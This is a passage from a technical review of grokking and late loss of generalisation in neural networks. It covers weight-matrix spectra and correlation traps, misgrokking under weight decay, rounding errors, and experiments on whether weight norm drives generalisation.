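The paper doesn't give the transformer's weight decay or the number of seeds. The weight decay matters because Nanda and colleagues used λ = 1, and Varma and colleagues saw no loss of generalisation when they kept training networks with weight decay on unchanged data. If the transformer had no weight decay, its loss of generalisation is consistent with Varma and colleagues' result and with the MNIST run. If it had λ = 1, a lack of weight decay cannot be the explanation.

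The closer analysis suggests that the transformer still contained the rule for addition after its accuracy fell. The rotation algorithm represents numbers as waves of a few frequencies, and the same three frequencies were the strongest at every stage. At peak accuracy they accounted for 89% of the variation in the embedding (the table of values that the network looks up for each number), but only 12% afterwards.

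Even so, when Prakash and Martin averaged the logits over all pairs of numbers, the correct answer still came out highest. The main wave in these averages was about seven times stronger than at the peak, so the rule's contribution had grown. The wrong answers presumably came from other contributions, which differ from pair to pair and had grown even more. Prakash and Martin call this catastrophic forgetting, but the rule seems to have remained in the network, outweighed by these other contributions.

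### The spectrum of a weight matrix

Prakash and Martin look for signs of lost generalisation in the network's weights alone, without test data. They use WeightWatcher, an open-source program that Martin wrote.

The weights of a layer form a matrix W, a grid of numbers that stretches the layer's inputs more in some directions than in others. Let N be the length of the grid's longer side and M the length of its shorter side. The eigenvalues of

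X = WᵀW / N

are the squares of the stretch factors, divided by N. Together they make up the spectrum of the matrix.

If the weights are independent random numbers with variance σ² and the matrix is large, almost every eigenvalue lies between

σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))².

For the 200 × 200 layer in the middle of the MNIST network, this range runs from 0 to 4σ².

Training creates patterns among the weights that produce eigenvalues above the random range. The number of eigenvalues of size s often falls in proportion to s^(−k), where k is the tail exponent. The smaller the exponent, the larger the share of very large eigenvalues. With k = 4, one in a thousand eigenvalues in the tail is more than ten times the size at which the tail begins. With k = 2 it is one in ten, and with k = 1.1 almost eight in ten.

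According to the theory behind WeightWatcher, a layer with an exponent above 5 or 6 is still close to random. Layers with exponents between 2 and that level have learned useful patterns, with 2 as the ideal value, and layers with exponents below 2 have overfitted. Prakash and Martin accept that exponents don't match accuracy perfectly, since some very well-trained networks have layers with large exponents.

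| Network | Measurement | Before generalising | Around peak test accuracy | After the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, λ = 0 | Average tail exponent, two layers | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, λ = 0 | Correlation traps, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| MNIST, λ = 0 | Correlation traps, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST, λ = 0.01 | Correlation traps, first layer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| MNIST, λ = 0.01 | Correlation traps, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
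| Modular addition | Average tail exponent, eight matrices | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Modular addition | Average correlation traps per matrix | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

On MNIST, the exponent fell as the network learned to generalise and kept falling as generalisation worsened. At peak accuracy the exponent was 2.9, some way above the supposed ideal. Prakash and Martin attribute this to the small training set, which they say makes some layers take longer to train fully.

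The earlier paper, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, describes the drop below 2 as starting before accuracy falls and continuing as it falls, which would make the drop an early warning. But the 2026 paper, by the same authors, places the drop just after accuracy had fallen significantly.

In modular addition, the exponent moved the other way after the peak and almost returned to its original value. A value of about 4 could therefore come from a transformer that has not yet generalised or from one that has generalised and then declined, so Prakash and Martin now treat the exponent as a secondary signal and rely mainly on correlation traps.

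### Correlation traps

WeightWatcher finds correlation traps by randomly shuffling the entries of a weight matrix, which keeps their values but destroys any pattern in their arrangement. The eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix should then fall within the range expected for random weights. A correlation trap is an eigenvalue that still lies far above this range.

Despite its name, a trap reflects unusual values, such as a few extremely large weights, rather than correlations between weights, which the shuffling has removed. Prakash and Martin prove that one such weight is enough, because the largest eigenvalue after shuffling is at least a²/N, where a is the size of the largest weight. In the 200 × 200 layer, this bound exceeds the random limit of 4σ² when a is more than 2√200 × σ, or about 28σ.

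The MNIST network developed extreme weights. With α = 8, the standard recipe starts every first-layer weight between about −0.29 and 0.29. After the fall, one had reached −14.78.

Prakash and Martin also drew the input pattern that the first layer amplifies most. Before the network generalised, the pattern looked like noise. At peak accuracy it was a smooth ring, and after accuracy fell it resembled a handwritten 8. They conclude that the network had memorised particular training images, or typical versions of them, and that this led to errors on new ones. In their earlier paper, they had said only that some layers overfit in a way "yet undetermined".

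### Measures that miss the fall

On MNIST, a rising weight norm can't be used to identify the fall in generalisation because the norm was already rising while the network improved. With α = 4, the norm was more informative because its average changed little as the network learned to generalise and was almost two-thirds higher in the period after the peak.

Prakash and Martin also tested three measures from earlier research on grokking:

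- Activation sparsity is the share of hidden units that are almost inactive, averaged over the training examples. It rose throughout the run, with a small dip around peak accuracy. A similar bend appeared with λ = 0.01, where accuracy barely fell afterwards, so the bend doesn't show whether a collapse will follow.
- Absolute weight entropy is calculated from the sizes of the weights, and earlier work had linked a sharp drop in it to generalisation. On MNIST it also dropped sharply during the collapse.
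- Approximate local circuit complexity measures how much the network's output probabilities change when a tenth of the weights are set to zero. Low values are supposed to indicate a stable solution that generalises, but the measure stayed low while test accuracy fell.

These measures do change late in training, but the same change can accompany better or worse test accuracy, so someone without test data could not tell whether accuracy was rising or falling.

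### Are the traps a cause or a marker?

The timing supports a connection between traps and the loss of generalisation. On MNIST, traps appeared as test accuracy began to fall, and the network without weight decay developed more traps and lost much more accuracy. The theory behind WeightWatcher had predicted that traps would harm generalisation, so Prakash and Martin had a reason to look for them in particular.

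The network with λ = 0.01 ended with two traps in its first layer and one in its second, yet its test accuracy stayed near the peak. The network that collapsed also had one trap in its second layer. A trap alone is therefore not enough to cause a large fall in test accuracy, although the number or size of the traps might matter.

The trap counts are also slightly uncertain. A table in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* lists one trap in each layer at peak accuracy for the run without weight decay, but according to the text there were none before the collapse. The 2026 paper gives zero.

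In their theoretical argument, Prakash and Martin compare a layer's weights to a statistical sample. A few extreme values can distort a sample's average, making it a poor guide to the population. They reason that a layer with extreme weights will similarly generalise badly. But a network's accuracy depends on its outputs, which extreme weights don't always affect. For example, if a ReLU unit is connected to a single pixel, multiplying that connection's weight and the unit's bias by 1,000 and dividing the unit's outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves every output of the network unchanged. The first layer now contains a trap, but the network generalises exactly as well as before.

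A direct test would be to remove a trap from a network whose test accuracy has declined and see whether the accuracy recovers. Comparing the network's outputs with and without the trap is a weaker test. Their later paper does this on random inputs, because a trap can be harmless or even useful for the task. A change in the outputs shows that the network depends on the trap, but not that the trap causes its mistakes.

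On current evidence, traps are a plausible marker of anti-grokking. They could also cause it, or the slow growth of a few weights could cause both the traps and the loss of accuracy.

### How the weights could grow so large

Cross-entropy can keep falling as a network's logits grow, but squared error eventually rises. The MNIST network was trained with squared error, so something other than pressure to enlarge its logits must have driven the growth in its weight norm.

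The optimiser is one possible cause. AdamW divides each weight's average recent gradient by the gradient's typical recent size, so a weight can move by almost the full learning rate even when its gradient is tiny, if the gradient keeps the same sign. At 0.0005 per step, a weight could move from −0.29 to −14.78 in about 29,000 steps, or 0.3% of the run. Weight decay would counteract this drift, which fits the result with λ = 0.01. Prakash and Martin did not repeat the run with another optimiser to test this explanation.

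As it stands, misgrokking doesn't explain the MNIST result. It involves a single switch between solutions, whereas the MNIST network changed twice, from poor generalisation to good and back to poor. To explain both changes, the theory of Lyu and colleagues would need an additional late phase.

### Sudden spikes in the loss

Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW can also make training unstable. The simplest example of instability is ordinary gradient descent on a parabolic loss with curvature c. With learning rate η, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc. If ηc = 1.9, the factor is −0.9, so the weight jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer each time. If ηc = 2.1, the factor is −1.1, so each jump is 10% larger than the last. In a neural network, the curvature often increases during training until ηc reaches the stability limit of 2.

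Itin (2026), in *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability*, discusses a related pattern that Thilak and colleagues reported in 2022 and called slingshots. In networks trained with adaptive optimisers, the weight norm grows and the training loss spikes, and late generalisation tends to occur around the same time. A series of spikes could conceivably cause anti-grokking too. Each spike would move the network away from its current solution, and it might then settle into another that fits the training data just as well but generalises worse.

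Itin tested whether spikes in the loss help networks to grok, using a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the pairs in addition mod 113. With weight decay λ = 1, three runs reached 95% test accuracy after 20,400, 14,600 and 14,500 steps. Limiting the size of the gradients reduced the largest loss after memorisation by a factor of about four or five in each run. With this limit, the networks reached 95% after 21,900, 14,200 and 18,400 steps, which was not a significant delay. Without weight decay, the spikes were larger, but none of the networks generalised within 50,000 steps, and their test accuracy ended at about 26%.

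*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) also found spikes without grokking. The experiment used addition mod 97 and kept certain symmetrical pairs of examples together, in either the training set or the test set. This removed grokking but not the spikes. The paper calls this arrangement of the data an "anti-grokking example", whereas Prakash and Martin use "anti-grokking" to mean a late fall in accuracy.

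These experiments count against the idea that spikes are enough to produce grokking. They don't show whether spikes can destroy generalisation, because the networks with the largest spikes had never generalised. In the MNIST run, training accuracy remained perfect while test accuracy fell, so any spikes must have been brief or too small to change the network's answers on the training images. Repeating that run with a limit on the gradients would be a better test.

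### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the resulting errors can stop a network from learning. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to the formula that turns logits into probabilities. This formula raises e to the power of each logit and divides the result for the right answer by the total for all answers.

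In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1. Once the right answer's logit is about 16 higher than every other logit, the wrong answers are therefore lost to rounding in the softmax sum. The right answer's calculated probability is then exactly 1 and the loss exactly 0, so the example no longer pushes that logit upwards. In 64-bit arithmetic, this happens only when the lead reaches about 36.

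A network without weight decay tends to move towards this point because, once it has memorised its training set, most of each update enlarges the logits. Prieto and colleagues trained such networks, with two hidden layers, on addition mod 113. With 40% of the pairs, learning stopped before test accuracy had improved. With larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise but stopped rising when the rounding errors set in. The errors came later with 64-bit numbers and earlier with 16-bit ones.

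They then replaced the exponential in the formula with a function that grows much more slowly. Networks trained on 40% of the pairs grokked without weight decay, even though their weight norm rose substantially. In another experiment, they removed the part of each update that only enlarges the logits, and the networks generalised without the usual delay. These results help explain why weight decay often seems necessary for grokking.

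These rounding errors are much less helpful for explaining the fall in accuracy on MNIST. Prakash and Martin used squared error, which doesn't involve the probability formula, and 64-bit numbers. The errors also stop useful updates, which should leave the network's accuracy roughly where it was. However, Prieto and colleagues note that weights contributing to wrong answers can still change after the updates for the right answer have vanished.

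The transformer for modular addition is a less certain case. The main wave in its average logits was about seven times stronger after the fall than at the peak, and such growth could cause rounding errors. These errors may have contributed to the fall if the transformer used cross-entropy and 32-bit numbers, which are common choices for this task.

### Evidence from other teams

Lin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a milder decline in *Network dynamics-based framework for understanding deep neural networks*, which first appeared in January 2025, a few months before Prakash and Martin's first report. They trained the same kind of three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images with large starting weights, but with a small amount of weight decay. Test accuracy rose after a long delay, peaked and then gradually declined.

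Lin and colleagues looked for the cause of the decline by adding random noise to either the training images or the network's weights and measuring how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. Before the network generalised, it tolerated image noise of only about 0.01, while test images typically differed from training images by about 0.1. Its tolerance rose above 0.1 when test accuracy jumped. With further training, the network tolerated even more image noise, but its tolerance of weight noise fluctuated more and more severely. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to this growing instability and see it as a reason to stop training early.

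Like the evidence for correlation traps, this result shows that two changes happened together but not that one caused the other. It does show that test accuracy can decline after grokking in a network trained with weight decay, whose weight norm had shrunk sharply just before it generalised. A mild decline therefore doesn't require a norm that grows throughout training. The result is similar to the slight drop that Prakash and Martin saw with λ = 0.01, but it doesn't confirm the much larger drop they saw without weight decay.

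Most grokking experiments are too short to test whether a network later stops generalising. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) discusses anti-grokking, but its runs last at most 50,000 steps. It predicts that the fall should show hysteresis, meaning that a network would not retrace the same path if the change were reversed, but leaves this for future work. Even the million-step run by Power and colleagues, which had no weight decay, ended too soon to reveal a later fall.

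Repeating the MNIST run independently would take little compute. The original took about 11 hours on a single workstation graphics card, and saving the measurements took a considerable part of that time. Running it with several seeds would show how often the fall occurs, and runs with a different optimiser or with limits on the gradients would help to separate the possible causes.

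## Can shrinking the weights undo generalisation?

The MNIST network that stopped generalising after millions of steps did so while its weights were growing, but shrinking the weights can also undo generalisation. In misgrokking, weight decay moves a network from a solution that generalises to one that fits the training data just as well but fails on new examples. If weight decay is too strong, it pulls the weights so close to zero that the network can't fit even its training data.

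### Fitting the data with fixed features

Misgrokking follows from Lyu and colleagues' theory of networks with large starting weights and weak weight decay. Early in training, such a network behaves like a kernel classifier, which measures a fixed set of features of each input and learns only how to combine them. The kernel is a formula that uses these features to score how similar two inputs are. The network's starting weights determine the features, each of which is how much the output would change if one weight changed slightly.

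The features stay fixed because the weights keep almost the same direction while weight decay shrinks them. Their scale at time t, relative to the standard starting weights, is

s = α e^(−λt)

In the networks that the theory covers, multiplying all the weights by s multiplies the output by s^L, where L is the number of layers. Lyu and colleagues also set up the network so that its output starts at zero. The output at time t is then roughly

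s^L × (sensitivity to a change of direction) × (change of direction so far)

As s falls, fitting the training data requires a larger change in direction. The table shows the change needed for an output of 10 in a two-layer network with α = 100, λ = 0.0001 and a sensitivity of 1.

| Time | Scale of the weights (s) | s² | Change of direction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 23,000 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
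| 46,000 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

By the last row, the network can no longer fit its data without changing its features. This happens when s has fallen to about 1, at

t ≈ ln(α)/λ = 4.605/0.0001 ≈ 46,000

Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, the switch would come after about 4.6 million steps.

The switch is short compared with the wait before it. For large enough α, the network still acts as a kernel classifier at 99% of the switching time, and it comes close to a late-phase solution at some point before 101%.

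### Two kinds of margin

After the switch, weight decay steers the network towards solutions that fit the training data with a small weight norm. For a classifier, this means a large margin. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs and answers +1 if this score is positive and −1 if it is negative. If it classifies every training example correctly, its margin is the smallest absolute score among those examples, divided by the weight norm. Without the division, doubling the weights would double the margin without changing any answer.

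There is more than one way to measure the size of the weights. The L2 margin uses the square root of the sum of their squares, and the L1 margin uses the sum of their absolute values. Take a single training example with inputs (3, 2, 2, 2, 2) and the right answer +1:

| Classifier's weights | Score | L2 margin | L1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 2, 2, 2) | 25 | 25/5 = 5 | 25/11 ≈ 2.3 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 3/1 = 3 | 3/1 = 3 |

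Spreading the weight over all five inputs gives the larger L2 margin. Putting it all on the strongest input gives the larger L1 margin.

Lyu and colleagues studied a simple network, the diagonal linear network, that moves from the first kind of classifier to the second. It multiplies input k by u_k² − v_k², where u_k and v_k are the numbers that training adjusts. All of them start at α, so every multiplier starts at zero. The network's fixed features are the inputs themselves, up to a constant, and its early solution is the linear classifier with the largest L2 margin.

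Weight decay penalises the sum of all the u_k² and v_k². A multiplier of 0.5 adds the least to this sum when u_k² is 0.5 and v_k is zero, and it then adds 0.5. The smallest possible squared norm is therefore the sum of the multipliers' absolute values, so the classifier that reaches a given score with the smallest norm has the largest L1 margin. In the example above, the spread-out classifier needs a squared norm of 0.44 to reach a score of 1, and the one that uses a single input needs only 0.33.

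### The same network on two datasets

Lyu and colleagues produced grokking by training the network on 256 examples, each with 100,000 inputs set randomly to +1 or −1. Only three of the inputs determined the right answer. The starting norm was 128 and λ was 0.001. The network soon fitted the training set but failed on new examples, because a classifier that spreads its weight over 100,000 inputs relies mostly on irrelevant ones. Test accuracy later rose sharply to 100%.

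The misgrokking experiment needed data that suit the early solution. Inputs were drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the two classes were then pushed apart along a random direction, leaving a gap of 25. With 32 training examples, the network fitted the training set and reached 100% test accuracy. After much longer training, its test accuracy dropped to nearly 50%, which is chance for two classes.

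The description of this dataset doesn't give the number of inputs, but assuming 100,000, as in the first experiment, shows how the drop can happen. A random direction then has a component of about 0.003 along each input. On a typical input, the averages of the two classes differ by only about 0.08, while the random variation has a typical size of 1, so that input alone would give the right answer about 52% of the time. A classifier with a large L2 margin combines all the inputs and detects the gap of 25. With so many inputs, some will correlate by chance with the answers in the 32 training examples, and a classifier with a large L1 margin relies on a few of these.

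In both experiments, weight decay moved the network towards a solution that used fewer inputs. This improved generalisation when three inputs determined the answer, but severely harmed it when every input carried a little of the evidence.

### What the theorems cover

Lyu and colleagues proved that the early solution is the kernel classifier with the largest L2 margin, in the limit where α grows without bound and λ shrinks as a power of α. The proof assumes training in infinitely small steps. Their result for the late phase is weaker. At some moment shortly after the switching time, the direction of the weights comes close to one that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for the largest margin (the KKT conditions), which a solution with a smaller margin can also satisfy. Boursier and colleagues note that the proof doesn't establish what the network does after that moment. Their own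 theorem describes the long run, but not for classification tasks like these two.

Neither phase's theorem covers test accuracy. For the task with three relevant inputs, Lyu and colleagues also derived upper limits on the error rate. The main term is 4k√(2 ln(2d)/n) for the late (L1) solution and 4√(kd/n) for the early (L2) solution, where k is the number of relevant inputs, d the number of inputs and n the number of examples. With k = 3 and d = 100,000, the first falls below 1 at about 3,500 examples and the second at 4.8 million. The theory therefore explains why the late solution should need far less data, but at 256 examples both limits exceed 1, so they guarantee nothing. An upper limit also can't prove that the early solution fails. The rise to 100% is an experimental result, as is the entire drop in misgrokking, for which the paper derives no error limit.

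The formula for the switching time, ln(α)/λ, applies to the same extreme case. A norm of 128 spread over the first network's 200,000 parameters gives each a typical size of about 0.29. The theory measures α relative to starting values of 1, so α is about 0.29 for this run and ln(α)/λ is negative. The formula omits a constant that matters less as α grows, and α is too small here for the formula to predict when the switch happens.

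The switch may not require weight decay. Earlier theory shows that networks of this kind approach large-margin solutions even at λ = 0, but extremely slowly. Lyu and colleagues trained a network on modular addition without weight decay, raising the learning rate as the loss fell, and test accuracy climbed from near zero to 100% only as t went from about 10^100 to 10^10,000. If the misgrokking network behaved similarly without weight decay, it would keep its good early solution for as long as anyone could train it.

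### Late solutions on image data

*Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence that the late kind of solution can be worse on realistic data. It compares fully connected networks that learn their own features with kernel classifiers, which correspond to the same networks with fixed features. The kernel classifiers had lower test error on standard image datasets.

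Their explanation is that feature learning leaves a network relying on a few distinct features, which makes its output change abruptly between inputs. The right label for an image hardly changes when the image is slightly stretched or shifted, so a smoother function suits the task better. They confirmed that the kernel classifiers' outputs varied less under these changes.

They also worked out how fast the error should fall with more data when the inputs lie on a sphere and the target is a random smooth function. For a very smooth target in d dimensions, the error falls as n^(−β), with

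β = (2(d − 1) + 2)/(d − 1) for the kernel method

β = ((d − 1) + 3)/(d − 1) for feature learning

In ten dimensions, the exponents are about 2.2 and 1.3, so ten times as much data divides the error by roughly 170 with the kernel method and 22 with feature learning. For rough targets, the two rates are equal. Petrini and colleagues derived these formulas using approximate arguments and checked them numerically.

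Omnigrok's results on MNIST seem to show the opposite: networks with large weights generalised poorly until the weights had shrunk. The difference may arise because Omnigrok's networks started with large random outputs, which can persist in the early solution as noise on test images. The kernel classifiers have no such starting output, and Lyu and colleagues removed it from their networks.

Petrini and colleagues compared separately trained models, so they did not observe a network losing accuracy as it moved from one kind of solution to the other. They also note that learning features improves performance for modern image architectures. Misgrokking on image data is therefore plausible for plain fully connected networks, but their comparison does not demonstrate it.

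### Weight decay that destroys the fit

Training accuracy distinguishes misgrokking from the effect of excessive weight decay. A misgrokking network still gets every training example right, because it has moved from one perfect fit of the training data to another. Excessive decay lowers training accuracy along with test accuracy.

Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, analysed how this happens in infinitely wide networks. For a network with L layers in which rescaling the weights only rescales the output, they found that

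rate of change of output = e^(−2(L−1)λt) × (push from the training data) − λL × (output)

Weight decay reduces the output directly, through the second term. It also weakens the push from the training data, because smaller weights make the corrections smaller. In a two-layer network, this push falls to 14% of its original strength at t = 1/λ and to 0.2% at t = 3/λ. Eventually the data can't counteract the decay. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari proved, for squared error, that the output on the training set then falls to zero. In a linear model, L is 1 and the push never weakens, so the network settles where the two terms balance.

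The same exponential factor appears in the proof by Lyu and colleagues, multiplied by α^(2(L−1)), so large starting weights keep the push strong for longer. Real networks of finite width can also avoid the predicted outcome by changing their features, which infinitely wide networks cannot do. This may be why a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell even digits from odd ones, followed the predicted rise in training loss for a while but did not end with an output of zero.

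Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari also found a decline in test accuracy in a practical image classifier, a large residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.01. Accuracy peaked after about two-thirds of an epoch and then fell. The time to the peak was inversely proportional to λ, so λ = 0.0001 would put it at around 66 epochs. In another experiment, they started with λ = 0.1 and divided it by ten whenever the training loss or training error began to rise. The network learned faster and ended with higher accuracy than one trained at the best constant λ, although the method didn't help when they also lowered the learning rate on a schedule. So the early harm from strong decay need not be permanent if the decay is reduced in time.

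The collapse can be abrupt. Imagine a network that multiplies three equal weights, a × a × a, and should output 1. With squared error, the training data push each weight up with a strength of a²(1 − a³), and weight decay pulls it down with a strength of λa. The two balance when

a(1 − a³) = λ

Starting from a = 1 with λ = 0.4, the weights settle at about 0.79 and the output at 0.49. The left-hand side never exceeds 0.47, so at λ = 0.5 no balance exists and the weights decay to zero. With two weights instead of three, the output would be 1 − λ, which shrinks smoothly as λ increases.

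### How much decay is too much?

On modular addition, stronger weight decay makes networks grok sooner, but above some threshold they fail to grok at all. In the two-layer ReLU network that Lyu and colleagues trained, weight decay above this threshold eventually made training accuracy collapse.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026) report fuller numbers in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 35% of the addition table mod 97, using cross-entropy, AdamW and a learning rate of 0.01. They did five runs of 100,000 steps for each value of λ.

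| λ | Share of each weight removed per step | Runs that grokked | Average step at which test accuracy reached 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 5 of 5 | 10,100 |
| 0.03 | 0.03% | 5 of 5 | 4,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 5 of 5 | 2,300 |
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 0 of 5 | – |
| 1.0 | 1% | 0 of 5 | – |

At λ = 0.3 and above, the weights fell almost to zero and test accuracy stayed at 1%, which is chance for 97 possible answers. A network with weights this small gives nearly the same logits for every pair, so it can't fit the training pairs either. The first layer's effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions a weight matrix uses, dropped to 1, whereas at λ = 0.1 it ended at about 116 out of 128.

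Manir and Rupa found a narrow workable range of weight decay strengths (λ) in a four-layer network trained by ordinary gradient descent with momentum on 20% of the same table. They ran three seeds for each λ. At λ = 0.00001, the network memorised its training pairs but never generalised within 400,000 steps. At each λ tested from 0.0001 to 0.001, all three runs grokked, and the average delay fell from 220,000 steps to about 25,000 as λ increased. At λ = 0.002, twice the best value, no run reached 99% training accuracy within 60,000 steps. Manir and Rupa call the workable range a Goldilocks regime, which differs from Omnigrok's Goldilocks zone, a range of weight norms.

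Depth seems to matter. At λ = 0.002, their two-layer network memorised, and most of its runs grokked, while a four-layer network with the same width and settings failed in all five runs. They first attribute this failure to memorisation too entrenched for the network to escape, but later say that weight decay prevented it from memorising at all. The later explanation fits the data better, because their results list no step at which the four-layer network memorised. It also agrees with the toy calculation, in which three weights collapse at a lower λ than two.

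The narrow range does not extend to their transformer, which they trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001. It grokked in every run from λ = 0.1 to λ = 5, the highest value they tried, and was fastest at λ = 5. At that setting, weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.5% per step, more than the 0.3% that wiped out Mehendale and Chopra's network. Scaling may explain part of the difference. Mehendale and Chopra's network divides its inputs by about 14 and its final output by 128, so it needs unusually large weights to produce a confident answer.

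These sweeps show that excessive decay prevents learning, but they do not clearly show that it can undo generalisation. The networks that failed under the strongest decay had not generalised first, and no experiment raised λ on a network that had already grokked. The CIFAR-10 result comes closer because test accuracy rose before it fell, but λ was high from the start and the network's best accuracy was well below what weaker decay allows.

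## Does weight norm cause these changes or only accompany them?

As weight decay shrinks a network, its logits usually shrink too, each training step changes the direction of the weights more, and the network's internal features change. To isolate the norm's effect, researchers have to vary it separately from these other changes. Their experiments show that on modular addition a larger norm can greatly lengthen the grokking delay, mostly by enlarging the logits. But networks can generalise while their norm rises, and some fail to generalise although it falls. None of these experiments tests whether raising the norm can destroy generalisation that a network has already achieved.

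### Grokking while the norm rises

In *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, Golechha (2024) trained a network on MNIST that grokked, with test accuracy improving late, while its weight norm kept rising. The setup followed Omnigrok's, with a three-layer network, 1,000 images, α = 8 and λ = 0.01, but Golechha subtracted the squared norm times 2 × 10^(−10) from the loss, so that larger weights lowered it. Although this multiplier is tiny, AdamW amplifies very small gradients. Once the training images produce almost no gradient, the added term would, with AdamW's default settings, push each weight away from zero about four times as hard as weight decay pulls it back.

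Golechha concludes that weight norm does not cause grokking. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that grokking doesn't require the norm to fall. A rising norm might still have lengthened the delay. The paper is also unclear about which loss the network used, because the text describes cross-entropy but the list of settings gives squared error. Singh and colleagues also saw networks generalise on modular arithmetic as their norm rose.

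*On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) reports one case, on the same images, in which the falling weight norm alone caused grokking. The experiment used cross-entropy, α = 100 and only 200 images. The paper adds that other cases of grokking don't need a change in norm.

*Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) argues that a falling norm is sufficient for grokking, even if it isn't necessary. The norm usually starts to fall before test accuracy rises, and smaller weights make a network less sensitive to small disturbances. Misgrokking is a counterexample, because weight decay there leads to a worse solution. Research on other kinds of penalty provides another.

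### Penalties other than weight decay

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, studied sparse recovery. In one version of the task, a model has to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 weighted sums. Many lists match all 30 sums, and weight decay selects the one with the smallest norm, which spreads small values over all 100 positions. If the sums use random weights, the squared error of that list is about 70% of the correct list's squared length, however long training lasts. When Notsawo and colleagues started from large weights and used only weight decay, the norm fell and the error dropped abruptly, but the model still had the wrong answer.

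A penalty on the sum of absolute values favours lists with few non-zero entries. With this penalty, the model grokked, matching the 30 sums early and recovering the right list much later.

The same penalty produced grokking in a small network trained on 40% of the pairs in addition mod 97, as did a penalty that favours weight matrices with few independent directions. With the penalty on absolute values, the ordinary weight norm rose even as the network generalised. Notsawo and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the delay is proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength) if the penalty favours a solution that generalises. Omnigrok's formula for weight decay has the same form. The slow drift after memorisation therefore seems to be a general effect of weak penalties, and the weight norm is only one quantity that can drift.

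### Subnetworks and features

Which weights a network uses may matter as much as how large they are. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) trained a network on addition mod 67 until it generalised, then deleted the smallest 60% of its weights. They reset the remaining weights to their original random values and retrained this subnetwork. Its test accuracy rose with almost no delay.

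A subnetwork also starts with a smaller norm than the full network. To check whether this explained the result, Minegishi and colleagues scaled down the starting weights of full networks to the same norm. These networks generalised much later than the subnetwork. The norms matched only at the start, though, and could change freely afterwards. The subnetwork also had a large advantage, because the researchers had used a network that had already learned the rule to choose which weights to keep.

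In a further experiment, they took networks that had memorised their training pairs and searched for weights to switch off, leaving the values of the others unchanged. Average test accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 epochs. Switching off weights also lowers the norm, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of norm.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues explain the delay by a change in features in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023). They trained a two-layer network to fit a polynomial, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network first fitted its training data with the features from its random starting weights, and generalised only after those features had changed. A constant that scales the network's output controlled how quickly they changed. In this account, large starting weights are one of several ways to keep the features fixed for a long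 time. Lyu and colleagues describe a similar switch, but in their theory weight decay causes it.

### Effective learning rate

A training step of a given length turns the weights less when their norm is larger. A step of length 0.1 can turn weights with a norm of 10 by about 0.6 degrees, but weights with a norm of 50 by only about 0.1 degrees. For optimisers such as Adam, the effective learning rate is the learning rate divided by the weight norm.

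Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, argue that this ratio is what matters. They trained transformers on 20% of the pairs in addition mod 117 for a million steps, with many combinations of learning rate and λ. They let the norm change freely in one set of runs and periodically rescaled the weights to their starting norm in the other. The rescaled networks generalised quickly with every random seed, whereas the others needed strong weight decay to do as well. When the norm was free, the learning rate had a larger effect than λ.

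Keeping the norm from growing also keeps the logits smaller, so we can't tell from this comparison which effect removed the delay. Lyle and colleagues provide better evidence by holding the norm of the weight matrices fixed and raising only the learning rate. After several hundred thousand steps at a rate too low for grokking, raising it to 0.01 made the networks generalise, but raising it to 0.001 did not. The delay could therefore end without a change in norm.

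### Holding the norm at different values

Manir and Rupa recorded the typical size of the weights in five networks of equal width when each one grokked. The values varied by about 15% around their average. Networks with ReLU and with GELU, a smoother alternative, generalised at almost the same norm, although one took nearly seven times as long as the other. Results like these, from ordinary training runs, can make it look as if a network must reach a particular norm before it generalises.

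Clamping the norm directly tests whether such a threshold exists. Omnigrok's de-grokking experiment held the norm at only one value, but Truong and colleagues used several in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 40% of the pairs in addition mod 59, with λ = 1. Without a clamp, the network generalised when its norm had fallen to about 54.6. They then repeated the training with the same starting weights and pairs, but held each network's norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6 after it had memorised the pairs. The table gives the median number of steps to 90% test accuracy over 16 runs per setting.

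| Held norm, relative to the usual norm | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

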